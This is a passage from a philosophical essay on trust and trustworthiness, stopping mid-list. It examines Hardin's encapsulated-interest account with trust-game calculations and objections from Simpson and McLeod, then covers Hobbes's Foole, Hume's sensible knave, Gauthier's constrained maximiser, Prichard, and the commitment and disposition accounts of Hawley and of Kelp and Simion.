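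Simpson illustrates a problem with Hardin's view that trust is a belief by describing cases in which people seem to trust without that belief. In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, the former convict Jean Valjean steals a bishop's silver. When the police bring him back, the bishop denies that there was a theft, gives him the candlesticks as well, and tells him to use the silver to become an honest man. Richard Holton describes a shopkeeper who puts a man convicted of petty theft on the till, because the man will never find a place in society if everyone refuses to trust him. Neither the bishop nor the shopkeeper has good evidence that the man he trusts will be honest.

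Hardin can reply that the shopkeeper and the bishop entrust something to a person they do not trust. According to Cook, Hardin separates trust from entrusting, and the shopkeeper may have excellent reasons to hand over the till without believing that the money is safe. This reply is a little strained for the bishop, whose gesture would mean less to Valjean if the bishop called it a gamble. But it suits a lender who wants to know whether the money will come back, since good reasons to take a risk do not make the risk smaller.

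### Other sources of trustworthiness

In the second chapter of *Trust and Trustworthiness*, Hardin considers what besides encapsulated interest could make people trustworthy. Some people may just be disposed to do what others count on them to do, with no further reason behind the disposition. Hardin calls such a disposition "bald". Somebody who returns borrowed books automatically might have one. It would be useful to her friends, but it explains very little, because saying that she is disposed to return books adds little to what they have already seen.

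A moral disposition does have a reason behind it, and Hardin describes two versions. A person may have a moral commitment to fulfilling any agreement she enters, explicitly or implicitly, or a strong commitment to being the sort of person who is reliable in joint ventures. Either commitment would lead her to repay a loan that nobody else knew about. Kant was concerned with this way of acting from duty.

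The threat of sanctions from other people can also make someone trustworthy. Hardin, following Hume, describes a group of one or two hundred people whose members can all watch one another. A thief there is unlikely to go unnoticed and may face anything from nagging to severe punishment. Larger societies need institutions, such as courts that enforce contracts, because most of their members are strangers.

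Norms are harder to classify. A borrower may follow the norm "repay what you borrow" because she accepts it, or because her neighbours will shun her if she doesn't. Hardin says that cooperation in a small group can be "over-determined", meaning that moral commitment and the wish to avoid sanctions would each be enough to produce it. He also suggests that a small society may not distinguish what is right from what is prudent, and may come to regard behaviour that serves everyone's interests as morally required.

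Hardin does not expect people to act on a duty just because they understand it. He says that someone can fully understand Hume's principle that people should keep their promises and still act as though it did not apply to them. Hume thought that anyone who obeyed such rules while everyone else ignored them would be the "cully", or dupe, of his own integrity. Hardin infers that the rules can oblige people only where a small community or a government upholds them. This is compatible with Hume's judgement that a borrower is still obliged to repay a secret loan, because the rule about promises can be in force across a society even when nobody can enforce it in a particular case.

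### How the future of a relationship gives someone a reason to pay

Faulkner explains Hardin's idea with an experiment called the trust game. X has £100 and can send it to Y. On the way it becomes £400, and Y decides how much, if any, to return. Suppose Y has promised to return half. If they play only once and Y cares only about money, she does better by keeping all £400 than by returning £200.

If they expect to play again, X can refuse to send anything more to a Y who has kept the £400. Y then has to compare £400 now and nothing afterwards with £200 now and £200 in every later round. Money in the next round is usually worth less to her than money today, because she has to wait for it and because there may be no next round. Let *d* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to the next round compared with the present one. If she would discount a certain payment to 0.95 of its value for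 the delay, and there is a four in five chance that the game continues, *d* is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. The round after next then has a weight of *d*², the one after that *d*³, and so on. Returning half every time is worth

200 + 200*d* + 200*d*² + 200*d*³ + … = 200 / (1 − *d*).

Y does at least as well by returning the money if 200 / (1 − *d*) is at least 400, which is true if *d* is at least 0.5. If *d* is 0.9, keeping her promise is worth £2,000 to her and breaking it is worth £400. X's interest in getting £200 back has become Y's interest too, because X will not send another £100 otherwise. This is encapsulation in its simplest form. Y's promise contributes to it even if she has no conscience, because she knows from it exactly what X is counting on, and so what she has to do to keep the game going.

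The arrangement depends on how much is at stake. Suppose that *d* is 0.9 and that X sends more than the usual £100 in one round but would go back to £100 in all later rounds. Those later rounds are worth £1,800 to Y now, and she will lose them if she keeps the money.

| X sends | Y keeps everything | Y returns half and the game goes on |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £400 | £200 + £1,800 = £2,000 |
| £500 | £2,000 | £1,000 + £1,800 = £2,800 |
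| £900 | £3,600 | £1,800 + £1,800 = £3,600 |
| £1,000 | £4,000 | £2,000 + £1,800 = £3,800 |

Y gains by cheating in a single round if the stakes exceed *d* / (1 − *d*) times their usual size, which is nine times if *d* is 0.9 and 99 times if *d* is 0.99. When *d* is 0.9, a round at ten times the usual stakes is therefore enough to give her an interest in cheating, even though she has made the same promise and still owes X half. Hardin similarly says, without the algebra, that even people with an ongoing relationship cannot rely on it for very large exchanges. He asks to whom anyone would sell a house in return for twenty years of monthly payments that no court would enforce.

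A modest conscience can change what Y does. In the £1,000 round she gains only £200 by cheating, so she will pay if she would give up slightly more than £200 to avoid breaking a promise. If they played only that round, she would gain £2,000 by cheating, so she would have to be willing to give up more than £2,000.

The table assumes that Y cannot easily replace X. Suppose instead that many people have £100 to send and none of them has heard of her. If she can find a new one every round, with *d* still at 0.9, cheating them all is worth £4,000, against £2,000 for dealing honestly with one person indefinitely. If she has to sit out one round after each theft, cheating is worth about £2,105, still slightly more than honesty. If she has to sit out two, it is worth about £1,476, less than honesty. A person's interest in one relationship thus depends on what else is available to her and on how quickly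 others learn of her conduct.

This may help explain why Hardin is pessimistic about trust between people who meet only online. He thinks their relationships are usually too thin to support it, and that encapsulated interest is likely to work online only if the two people also know each other offline.

Cook illustrates the mechanism outside the laboratory with the anthropologist Jean Ensminger's study of the Orma, cattle herders in north-eastern Kenya. Orma families keep many of their cattle in remote camps, where the owner cannot watch them. Their sons used to do the herding, but many are now at school, so the owners hire herders from outside the family. They pay these herders more than the market wage and treat some of them as adopted sons. The job is then worth more than the herder could expect elsewhere, so he has more to lose by neglecting the cattle. Ensminger concludes that the case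 fits Hardin's account well. Cook also reports that the accounting between owner and herder becomes looser over time and that a sense of loyalty to the relationship develops. A loyal herder might guard the cattle even if a thief offered him more than his future wages. Hardin can count that as encapsulation too, since the herder now values the relationship for itself, but his wage is no longer his only reason to guard the cattle.

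### The last round

The arithmetic so far assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. Faulkner points out that if both players do know, a profitable relationship never starts. Suppose that there will be exactly ten rounds. In the tenth, Y has no future exchanges to protect and will keep the £400, so X, foreseeing this, will send nothing. Y then has nothing to gain by being honest in the ninth round, so X will send nothing in that round either. The same reasoning rules out the eighth round and every one before it. This argument, known as backward induction, assumes that both players care only about the money and that each is sure the other will reason in this way. If X thinks that Y might be honest, the first few rounds may be worth the risk.

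Hardin takes his example of a relationship that ends badly from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel has charge of a large sum of army money. For years, after each inspection, he secretly lends it to a merchant called Trifonov, who trades with it at a fair and returns it with interest and a present. Then the colonel learns that he is about to lose his command and asks for the last loan back, and Trifonov replies that he has never had any money from him. The colonel cannot sue, because he had no right to lend the money. Trifonov was as obliged to repay the last loan as the earlier ones, but he had repaid those because he wanted to borrow again, and a colonel without a command had nothing more to lend.

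Marriage usually avoids this problem. Spouses who expect to stay together have a stake in almost every aspect of each other's welfare, and neither knows which exchange will be the last. If they decide to divorce, the relationship has an end date, and someone who would never have touched the other's savings may empty the joint account before the hearing. Many divorcing couples still treat each other fairly. Some have children and will have to deal with each other for years, so Hardin's account easily explains their fairness. Others have no such tie, and their fairness has to come from lasting affection or a sense of obligation.

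### Hardin on moral commitment

Hardin calls moral commitment a credible alternative basis for trust, and says that if he knows someone is morally committed to keeping an agreement, he can trust them in that sense. But he thinks such trust applies to few relationships, even offline, and that encapsulated interest is "far more common". Cook says his definition leaves out acts done purely because they are right, though she thinks many apparent examples of such acts look more like encapsulated interest on closer inspection.

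Hardin also argues that moral character cannot explain a familiar pattern of trust. Suppose that Amir trusts Beth to repay a loan and Carl distrusts her. Beth is a close friend of Amir's and would repay him, but she barely knows Carl and would cheat him, so neither man is mistaken. If trustworthiness were a matter of character or moral commitment, Hardin argues, one of them would have to be mistaken, Carl if Beth has the right character and Amir if she lacks it. Encapsulated interest can explain why both are right, because Beth values her relationship with Amir and has none with Carl.

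The argument succeeds against the view that a trustworthy person is equally trustworthy towards everyone, which is roughly what Potter calls full trustworthiness. It is weaker against the view that people have moral commitments to particular people. A solicitor has duties to her client that she does not have to the other side. The client can trust her to keep his secrets and the opponent can rightly refuse to tell her any, and her conscience explains both attitudes. Beth may similarly have promised to repay Amir and told Carl plainly that she regarded his money as a gift.

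Trusters who seem to disagree may also both be reasonable. Amir and Carl may have different evidence about Beth, and one can be mistaken without being unreasonable. Or they may both judge her character correctly but be trusting her with different things. If her sense of duty would make her pay £100 but not £10,000, she may be a good risk for Amir, who is lending £100, and a bad one for Carl, who is thinking of lending £10,000.

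Hardin's argument succeeds if Beth has made the same promise to both men about the same sum and would keep it only to Amir. A commitment to keeping promises would make her pay Carl as well, so something else explains why she pays Amir. But this shows only that moral commitment is not Beth's motive. It gives no reason to think that many people are like Beth, or that someone who pays both men does so from interest. If Beth instead repays lenders she will never meet again as regularly as she repays her friends, encapsulated interest has trouble explaining her conduct.

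### Strangers and single encounters

Faulkner objects that X's interests can be part of Y's only while their exchanges continue. If they will meet only once, there is nothing to gain by acting as if they will meet again. His everyday examples of trust include following a stranger's directions, where the person asking may leave town by train an hour later. Whether it could be rational for the stranger to be trustworthy in such a case is a large, separate question, but Hardin's account seems to imply that nobody could even trust the stranger.

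Hardin largely accepts this. He says that people cannot have ongoing relationships of this kind with vast numbers of others, so encapsulated interest cannot regulate their dealings with everyone. He thinks that when we hire a plumber on a neighbour's recommendation, we rely on the plumber without trusting them in any strong sense. He could also point out that some encounters that look isolated are not. The plumber may never work for us again but will want to keep working for the neighbour, so the neighbour's opinion gives the plumber an interest in doing our job well.

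The stranger giving directions has no such interest. Hardin could reply that the stranger has nothing to gain by lying either, and that we rely on this indifference. One difficulty is that a traveller whom a stranger deliberately sends the wrong way for amusement feels wronged, whereas on Baier's view reliance that falls short of trust can only be disappointed. This does not quite refute Hardin, because people can feel wronged by someone they never trusted, such as a pickpocket. But the traveller's complaint is more specific, because the stranger used a request for help to cause harm.

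Much of this dispute is about how widely to use the word "trust", and Hardin is entitled to use it narrowly. The more important difficulty is explaining why people mostly do get honest directions from strangers. If encapsulated interest accounts for trustworthiness only within lasting relationships, Hardin needs something else to account for the rest. The alternatives he lists are moral and bald dispositions, norms, and the ways other people could punish dishonesty. Punishment is unlikely to explain the stranger's honesty, because the traveller will be gone before anybody could impose it.

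### Simpson's case for moral character

Thomas Simpson argues against Hardin that self-interested responses to outside rewards and penalties cannot explain many socially important forms of trustworthiness. He thinks moral character plausibly explains some of them. He needs to show only that some important part of trustworthy behaviour comes from character, not that most of it does.

Simpson connects this to the stability of trust. Someone who makes others reliable by threatening or deceiving them has to keep the threat credible or the deception intact, because the others lose their reason to comply if it fails. A person who has accepted another's trust and sees that as a reason to act keeps that reason through a much wider range of changes. The trust game illustrates this, although Simpson does not use it here. A Y who returns half because she promised to will do so in the £1,000 round and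 in the tenth round of ten. X does not need to know how heavily she discounts the future or whether she has found somebody else to play with. If only self-interest keeps Y honest, X has to keep track of such things and will sometimes get them wrong.

Hardin can reasonably reply that even if character would be a better basis for trust, it can be hard to know whether a particular person has it. X may more easily see that Y needs next month's transfer than that she has integrity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though critical of Hardin, allows that his account may help explain trust between people who can predict little about each other's motives except where their self-interest lies. A truster may sensibly look first for an interest in being trustworthy, while hoping that the person also has good character in case that interest changes.

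Hardin's claim that moral commitment is uncommon is less secure, because he asserts it in *Internet Capital* without giving figures. Simpson thinks that accounts like Hardin's owe much of their appeal to a background assumption that people mostly try to do as well for themselves as they can, except with family and close friends. Such accounts also explain cooperation using only beliefs and desires, so they combine easily with standard theories of rational choice. That makes the theory attractive, but it is not evidence that people lack moral commitments. It is an empirical question how many people keep a promise when nobody will know and they have nothing further to gain.

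Another worry concerns the word "interest". Simpson considers an egoist, who cares about other people only when their welfare affects her own. He argues that a theory of trust leaves something out if the egoist could endorse everything it says about trust's value, and she could fully endorse the repeated trust game. Hardin can answer that encapsulation also covers parents and close friends, whose concern for each other is nothing like the egoist's. But he then needs a limit on what counts as an interest. If Y's love for X gives her an interest in X's welfare, her devotion to honesty might seem to give her an interest in keeping her word. If Hardin counted that too, encapsulated interest would explain every kind of trustworthiness and could not be "far more common" than moral commitment. He avoids this by excluding purely moral motives, which keeps his claim substantive and leaves open the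 possibility that Simpson is right.

### The sexist employer

Carolyn McLeod, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, objects that encapsulated interest can be present in someone untrustworthy. She imagines a male employer who treats the women who work for him reasonably well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about having sex with them. The women have an interest in his not thinking of them this way, but because they don't know about the daydreams, he can ignore that interest and still keep them by serving enough of their other interests. He values the relationship and takes many of their interests as his own, so on Hardin's account he would seem trustworthy. McLeod says the women would disagree if they knew why he employed them, and concludes that Hardin has described reliability, not trustworthiness.

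Hardin can reply that trust concerns particular matters. If an employee trusts her employer to pay her on time, he has an interest in paying her, and she is right to expect her wages. If she trusts him to regard her as a colleague, he has no interest in doing so as long as he can hide his thoughts, and Hardin's account correctly implies that he is untrustworthy in that matter. So Hardin does not have to call him trustworthy without qualification.

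Hardin can also explain part of the women's reaction by what the motive implies about the employer's future behavior. An employer who treats a woman well because of his fantasies may stop if he loses interest in her, or may treat her badly if she discovers the fantasies and complains. He resembles Kant's merchant, who charges honest prices only while doing so is good for trade. Anyone who learned of such a motive would have reason to revise their predictions, including those about wages.

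But suppose that the employer's fantasies never fade and that he pays every woman fairly until she retires. If the women learned the truth, they could still object that he had never been trustworthy, and they could not base that complaint on anything he was going to do. Hardin could say that they are objecting to his lack of respect for them and using the word "untrustworthy" loosely. That answer is consistent, but it requires Hardin to treat the employer's reason for treating the women well as irrelevant to whether they could trust him to do so. McLeod's example is therefore a stronger objection to encapsulated interest as a definition of trustworthiness than as a guide to whom one can safely rely on for wages.

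## Whether it is rational to be trustworthy when it does not pay

McLeod's employer pays fair wages because he wants something in return. Philosophers have been more troubled by the case in which a trustee has nothing to gain by being trustworthy, because two people deal with each other once, without witnesses, and will never meet again. In Hume's example of a secret loan, which is close to this case, the borrower owes the money but would lose little or nothing by keeping it.

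Faulkner gives three conditions that together make it look irrational to rely on another person.

1. The truster needs to rely on someone, and knows that the worst outcome is to do their own part while the other person does not.
2. The truster knows that they will deal with each other only once, or a fixed number of times.
3. The truster knows nothing about this person's particular motives, but knows that people in general have a motive to be unreliable.

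A single round of the trust game meets all three. Y does better by keeping everything, and X has no reason to think she is an exception. So X should apparently keep his £100, although both would be better off if he sent it and she shared. Faulkner compares this to other sceptical problems in philosophy, because the argument seems sound, yet people rely on strangers all the time.

In practice people usually avoid the problem by removing the second or third condition. They sign a contract that a court will enforce, or arrange to deal with each other again, as in Hardin's repeated exchanges. The philosopher David Gauthier objects that this misses the point. Faulkner calls such solutions external, whereas an internal solution would show that reliance is rational even when all three conditions hold. Gauthier looks for an internal solution in the benefit both people get from cooperating, and Philip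 Pettit looks for one in the desire for other people's good opinion. Any internal solution has to explain why Y would return the money, since X has no reason to send it to someone who would be foolish to give any back.

### Hobbes's Foole

Thomas Hobbes discusses Y's position in *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He imagines a "Foole" who says in his heart that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make covenants, that they sometimes break them, and that we may call this injustice. He doubts only that injustice is always against reason. He argues that each person has to look after their own preservation and contentment, so if someone could win a kingdom by breaking his word, and be safe from everyone afterwards, the Foole does not see why doing so would be unreasonable.

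Hobbes thinks promises do not bind the parties when neither has any security that the other will perform. For him, the question of whether it is rational to keep a promise therefore arises only if one party has already performed or some power can make the other perform. A borrower who has received the money faces this question because the lender has already performed.

Hobbes argues that we should judge a choice by what the person could foresee. Someone who does a thing that tends to destroy him has not acted reasonably just because an accident saved him. Hobbes holds that nobody can survive without allies where there is no government. A man who breaks his covenant shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him, so an alliance will accept or keep him only by mistake. He cannot reasonably rely on other people's mistakes for his safety, so breaking the covenant is against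 reason even if he gets away with it.

This is a good answer to anyone who announces the Foole's opinion or breaks covenants openly, but a Foole might keep quiet and cheat in secret. Hobbes can reply that such a person might still be found out, and that exclusion would be fatal. The strength of this reply depends on how much the cheat stands to gain and lose. If cheating gains £100 and discovery would cost the equivalent of £100,000, cheating is a bad bet whenever the chance of discovery is above one in a thousand. If discovery would cost only £200, because the cheat can easily find new friends, it is a bad bet only when the chance is above one in two. Hobbes's argument is therefore stronger where people depend heavily on a few allies than among strangers in a large and orderly city.

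Hobbes did not think that everyone keeps promises for this reason. The just man scorns to owe the contentment of his life to fraud or breach of promise, so he does not need the reply to the Foole as a reason to keep his word. Hobbes attributes this scorn to "a certain nobleness or gallantness of courage, rarely found".

### Hume's sensible knave

Hume discusses both a person who is honest when others are not and a person who is dishonest when others are honest. The honest one appears in *Of the origin of government*, a section of the *Treatise*. Hume says that people prefer what is near to what is remote, even when they know that the remote thing is better. The gain from a dishonest act is immediate, while the damage to social order seems far away. Every dishonest act also gives other people an example to imitate and a new reason to be dishonest. Hume writes that if he alone held back, he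 would be "the cully of my integrity", meaning its dupe. He thinks we cannot cure this preference for the near but can change our circumstances, by appointing magistrates who have an immediate interest in enforcing justice. Faulkner would class this as an external solution, and it does not help in dealings that no magistrate will hear about.

Hume describes a dishonest person, the "sensible knave", in the *Conclusion* to the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume has been arguing that every virtue serves the interest of the person who has it, but he admits that justice may be an exception. The knave accepts that society could not survive without respect for property, but he sees that a particular dishonest act may add a good deal to his fortune without doing society considerable harm. He agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, and he follows that rule while taking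 advantage of all the exceptions. Hobbes's warning has less effect on the knave than on the Foole, because the knave cheats only when he is unlikely to be discovered.

Hume concedes that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, "it will be a little difficult to find any" that will convince him. If the man feels no reluctance at the thought of treachery, he has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and we can expect him to behave accordingly. Hume then explains why honest people should not envy him. They value peace of mind and want to look back on their conduct with satisfaction. They also often see knaves ruin themselves, because someone who means to cheat only moderately and secretly will one day meet a temptation too great for him. Even the successful knave has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

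Honest people have peace of mind to lose, but the knave may not. The point about temptation could worry him, though. His policy requires him to judge correctly which occasions are safe exceptions at the very moment when a nearby gain is distorting his judgement. If he knows this about himself, he may do better to follow the rule without exceptions. But this argument does not apply to a knave with good judgement and strong nerves, and according to *Hume's Ethics* (2023) it is debatable whether Hume has a fully satisfactory answer to the knave.

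### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without assuming that the Foole has any moral feelings. He was finishing *Morals by Agreement* (1986) when he gave his Stanford lecture *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983). The book came out of almost twenty years' work on a contractarian theory of morality, which derives moral requirements from what people would agree to. Part of it is about whether it is rational to keep an agreement that it was rational to make.

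Suppose two strangers agree to exchange a book for a record by post. They will send their parcels on the same day, and neither can trace the other afterwards. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outcomes might have these values for the owner of the book.

| What happens | Value to the owner of the book |
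|---|---|
| She keeps the book and receives the record | 1 |
| Both send their parcels | 2/3 |
| Neither sends anything | 1/3 |
| She sends the book and receives nothing | 0 |

Gauthier asks what sort of person it would be best to be in such situations. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever will bring her the most, so she keeps an agreement only when breaking it would bring her less. A constrained maximiser is willing to keep fair agreements with people who will probably keep them too. She compares what she expects from keeping the agreement with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she could get by cheating. When she expects the other person to cheat, she sends nothing, so her constraint does not make her easy to exploit.

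In the simplest version of the argument, everyone can see what sort of person everyone else is.

1. If the owner of the book is a straightforward maximiser, the other person can see that she will cheat and sends nothing. She gets 1/3.
2. If she is a constrained maximiser and meets another, both send their parcels and she gets 2/3.
3. If she is a constrained maximiser and meets a straightforward maximiser, neither sends anything and she gets 1/3.
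4. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. As one of them she can expect 1/3 + *r*/3, which is more than 1/3 as long as there are any others.
5. She therefore does better, in terms of her own interests, as a constrained maximiser.
6. If it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it, even though on the day she would gain by keeping the book.

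Some game theorists regard Gauthier's conclusion as contradictory because they take payoffs to represent whatever the players would choose. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* shows how to avoid the contradiction. If payoffs instead measure what each person prefers when choosing alone, they do not determine what it is rational to do when two people's choices affect each other. Gauthier might still be wrong, but his conclusion would not contradict the definition of a payoff.

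In *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, Mintoff (1993) discusses a difficulty at the second step. If each constrained maximiser will send a parcel only if she expects the other to, both may wait indefinitely for evidence that the other will. Redefining constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with constrained maximisers would be circular. Richmond Campbell proposes instead that they look for a more specific property in others, such as being ready to cooperate with someone who has already cooperated. This suits loans well, because the lender goes first and wants to know whether the borrower is someone who repays once she has the money.

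The sixth step is the most doubtful. Before the loan, the borrower's disposition to repay is useful because it persuades the lender to lend. By the first of the next month she already has the money, and acting on the disposition will cost her £100. Many useful dispositions also lead to foolish acts. People might leave a shopkeeper alone because he is disposed to take revenge whatever the harm to himself, but it would be foolish of him to burn down his own shop to hurt a thief. A defender of Gauthier can reply that the borrower who repays is still better off than if she had never borrowed, while the shopkeeper is worse off than if he had never been vengeful. This difference makes repaying look less foolish, but it does not show that keeping the money would be unreasonable, since she would then be better off still.

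### When people can only partly read each other

Nobody can read other people as perfectly as the simple argument requires. Gauthier therefore gives a second argument for people who are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. In this argument, *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to recognise him and be exploited. With the values in the table above, each type can expect the following.

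- A constrained maximiser gets 1/3 from non-cooperation, gains a further 1/3 when she cooperates successfully and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her. Her average is 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.
- A straightforward maximiser gets 1/3 from non-cooperation and gains a further 2/3 when he exploits somebody. His average is 1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first average is larger if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is more than 2*rq*, which simplifies to

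*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

With these payoffs, the condition in *Morals by Agreement* requires successful recognition (*p*) to be more than three times as likely as exploitation (*q*) if half the population are constrained maximisers. If *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a constrained maximiser averages about 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, the constrained maximiser averages about 0.42 and the straightforward one 0.43.

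| Proportion of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Highest *q* she can afford if *p* is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 25% | 5 | 20% |
| 10% | 11 | 9% |

The condition is easy to meet in a community where most people are constrained maximisers. Where few are, it is very hard to meet, and even an excellent judge of character could lose by being honest. The ratio would have to be higher if cheating were worth more compared with cooperation.

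Gauthier's calculation treats the proportion of constrained maximisers as fixed while one person decides which type to be. Mintoff objects that this is inconsistent, because Gauthier insists that people deciding whether to cooperate must take into account that others are choosing too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, likewise argues that the reasoning may apply only to a single actor who enters a population that follows simple rules. A newcomer to a town of habitually honest people would be wise to become honest, but that does not explain how rational people who are all choosing at once would become honest in the first place.

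### The Viceroy and the Monarch

The condition also gives straightforward maximisers a reason to become better at looking honest, since that raises *q*. Faulkner develops this into an objection with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Blue jays avoid the brightly coloured Monarch butterfly because it tastes bad. On the traditional account, the Viceroy is good to eat, but blue jays avoid it too because it looks like a Monarch. Suppose that at first only bad-tasting butterflies are colourful, and only constrained maximisers present themselves as such. Everyone can then rely on appearances. But this gives mimics an advantage, so their numbers will grow. As deception increases, people will rely on each other less, though some reliance must survive or deceivers would have nothing to exploit. According to Sober, where such a system settles depends on the details of how it changes.

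Gauthier's figures show how the decline might go. If half the population is constrained, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, honesty pays. If the deceivers then improve until *q* is 0.3, dishonesty pays better and some people will switch to it. Once only 40% are constrained, the ratio of *p* to *q* has to exceed 3.5 for honesty to pay. Honesty then requires better recognition than it did before, although recognition has become worse.

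Gauthier can reply that constrained maximisers learn too. He says that they must cultivate their ability to tell sincere people from insincere ones. They can ask around, begin with small loans and watch how people treat those who can do nothing for them. Pretending may also be hard to keep up. Hume suggests that moderate knaves eventually meet a temptation too great for them. So honesty could remain the better policy in some societies, and perhaps in most we know.

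But this reply relies on facts about people, which Faulkner's third condition excludes. If X knows that most people in his society are constrained maximisers, or that he can usually spot the others, he is no longer ignorant of Y's motives. Faulkner concludes that Gauthier has not found an internal solution. Gauthier seems to show that honesty can serve a person's interests in a community where people can judge each other fairly well, but not that it does so in complete ignorance.

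Faulkner also objects to the kind of trustworthiness Gauthier defends. Constrained maximisers are trustworthy only towards people like themselves. Suppose that a borrower discovers, after taking the loan, that the lender cheats his own creditors. On Faulkner's reading of Gauthier, she apparently loses her reason to repay him. Hobbes rejects this exception, arguing that if a man's faults are enough to release us from our covenant with him, they should have been enough to stop us from making it. Faulkner thinks that other considerations may outweigh a trustworthy person's reason to repay, but that the reason does not disappear because of who the lender is.

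He traces the difficulty to an argument by Bernard Williams. Williams imagines a hunter who has made a kill and would rather keep it for his family. The hunter benefits when others tell him the truth and would lose by telling it himself. People who value honesty only for its benefits will always meet cases like this. Williams infers that a society needs its members to value trustworthy acts for their own sake, and that no argument starting from an individual's interests could show that they have such value. At most, such an argument could show that individuals benefit from behaving as if they did, which a hypocrite could accept. Williams is probably right about what societies need, but agreeing with him does not commit the hunter to telling the truth.

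### Prichard's objection

H. A. Prichard thought that philosophers should never have tried to show that doing our duty benefits us. His *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912) describes people who have begun to find their obligations irksome and ask whether there is really any reason to do what they have always thought they ought to do. Plato, Butler and Mill, among others, answered that doing it will make them happier. Prichard objects that if the question is why we should keep our engagements at a loss to ourselves, this answer "only makes us want to keep them" and does not convince us that we ought to. Hurka's *Underivative Duty* (2010) explains that, for Prichard, the only possible answer to "Why ought I to do what I morally ought to do?" is that you morally ought to.

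Prichard accepts that we can sometimes give reasons for particular duties. Someone may not see why she should give a man a present until she remembers his kindness to her, and a borrower may need reminding that the money was a loan. But once the borrower has the relevant facts, he thinks, she sees directly that she ought to repay, much as she sees that a three-sided figure must have three angles. The reason she ought to repay is that she incurred the debt.

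Hurka points to another part of Prichard's view, that the reason for a duty belongs to the duty itself. Prichard uses this against people who derive every duty from the good it produces, but it applies equally to arguments from self-interest. If a borrower ought to repay because repaying shows people that she is reliable, then her real duty is to show people that she is reliable. Repaying a secret loan shows nobody anything, so she would have no duty to repay it. Yet Hume's secret borrower plainly still owes the money.

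Prichard is right that profit cannot turn an act into a duty, but Hobbes and Gauthier can reply that the Foole asked a different question. He admits that breaking a covenant is unjust, and wants to know what reason he has to avoid injustice. Telling him again that he ought to keep his word only repeats what he has already granted. Mintoff describes two ways to respond to such a person. We can refuse the demand that morality be justified to each person's reason, as Prichard does, or accept it and look for a justification, as Gauthier does. Refusing seems reasonable if we want to know what the Foole owes, but not if we are thinking of lending him money, because then we need to know what might move him.

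Prichard separates these matters when he says that if we pay our bills only because we fear the county court, we have done what we ought, though not as we ought. He also believes that to feel that we ought to pay is already to be moved towards paying. This makes him a kind of internalist, although Falk later treated him as someone who had detached duty from motive. Prichard can therefore explain why honest people repay loans when it does not profit them, since their feeling of obligation gives them a motive. As in other versions of internalism, that motive could be too weak to make them repay.

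None of this is likely to move the sensible knave. Suppose he has secretly borrowed £100 from a traveller who is about to leave the country, and rightly believes he will never be found out. Hobbes's threat of exclusion does not apply to him, and he gained any benefit of seeming trustworthy when the traveller handed over the money. Repaying would only leave him £100 poorer. He still owes the money, because he promised to return it and the traveller has not released him. If he keeps it, he wrongs the traveller, even if the traveller was foolish to expect repayment. If the debt lapsed as soon as it became unprofitable to pay, the traveller would merely have made a bad prediction.

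## Whether the motive matters to being trustworthy

Suppose the knave wrongly believes that the traveller has told people about the loan, and repays the £100 to protect his own reputation. He has done what he owed. If he always paid for reasons like this, he could be trustworthy on the accounts that require no particular motive, but not on those that require a good one. The accounts also differ on what is binding.

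### Keeping commitments

Katherine Hawley's account requires no particular motive. Metapsychology's review of her 2019 book, *How To Be Trustworthy*, quotes her as holding that "to be trustworthy is to live up to one's commitments". Simion and Kelp (2023) explain in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that this is a negative account, because what matters is avoiding unfulfilled commitments. That takes caution in accepting commitments as well as diligence in meeting them. A borrower who promises to repay on the first of the month goes wrong in making the promise if she could easily have worked out that she would have no money until the fifth.

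Andrew Kirton, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security* (2020), notes that for Hawley commitments can arise without promises, through roles, conventions and mutual expectations, unless we warn others not to rely on us. Hawley considers a couple in which one partner has come to rely on the other to cook. If the cook has made no commitment, it is appropriate for the partner to feel grateful for a meal, but not to feel betrayed when there is none. Commitments differ from obligations. In another of her examples, two armed strangers meet in a lawless desert. Each is obliged not to murder the other, but neither has committed to anything.

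Hawley's account implies that a person can be trustworthy by committing to very little. A friend who warns everyone not to count on her breaks no commitments. Simion and Kelp object that refusing every commitment does not make someone trustworthy, and that accepting commitments and sometimes failing to meet them may be better. They are right if we are choosing a borrower, since a friend who never commits to repaying is no use to a lender. But she has not let anybody down, and Hawley's account explains why nobody can complain about her.

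Matthew Bennett argues in *Demoralising Trust* that Hawley's account needs to include motives. In his example, Charlie agrees to come to dinner on Thursday, forgets, and accepts an invitation from David for the same evening. David happens to be inviting her to the same dinner, so Charlie will keep her original commitment only by accident, and her arrival will be no evidence that she is trustworthy. The example shows that keeping a commitment by luck is not enough, but not that a particular motive is necessary. Charlie would have let her host down on almost any other Thursday, and an account that covered how she would behave on those occasions could explain what is wrong with her without mentioning motives.

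### The strength of a disposition

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion have proposed that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, whatever the motive behind it. *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation* (Simion and Willard-Kyle, 2023) sets out this account in three definitions.

1. **Maximal trustworthiness.** Someone is maximally trustworthy to do a thing if and only if their disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it is as strong as possible.
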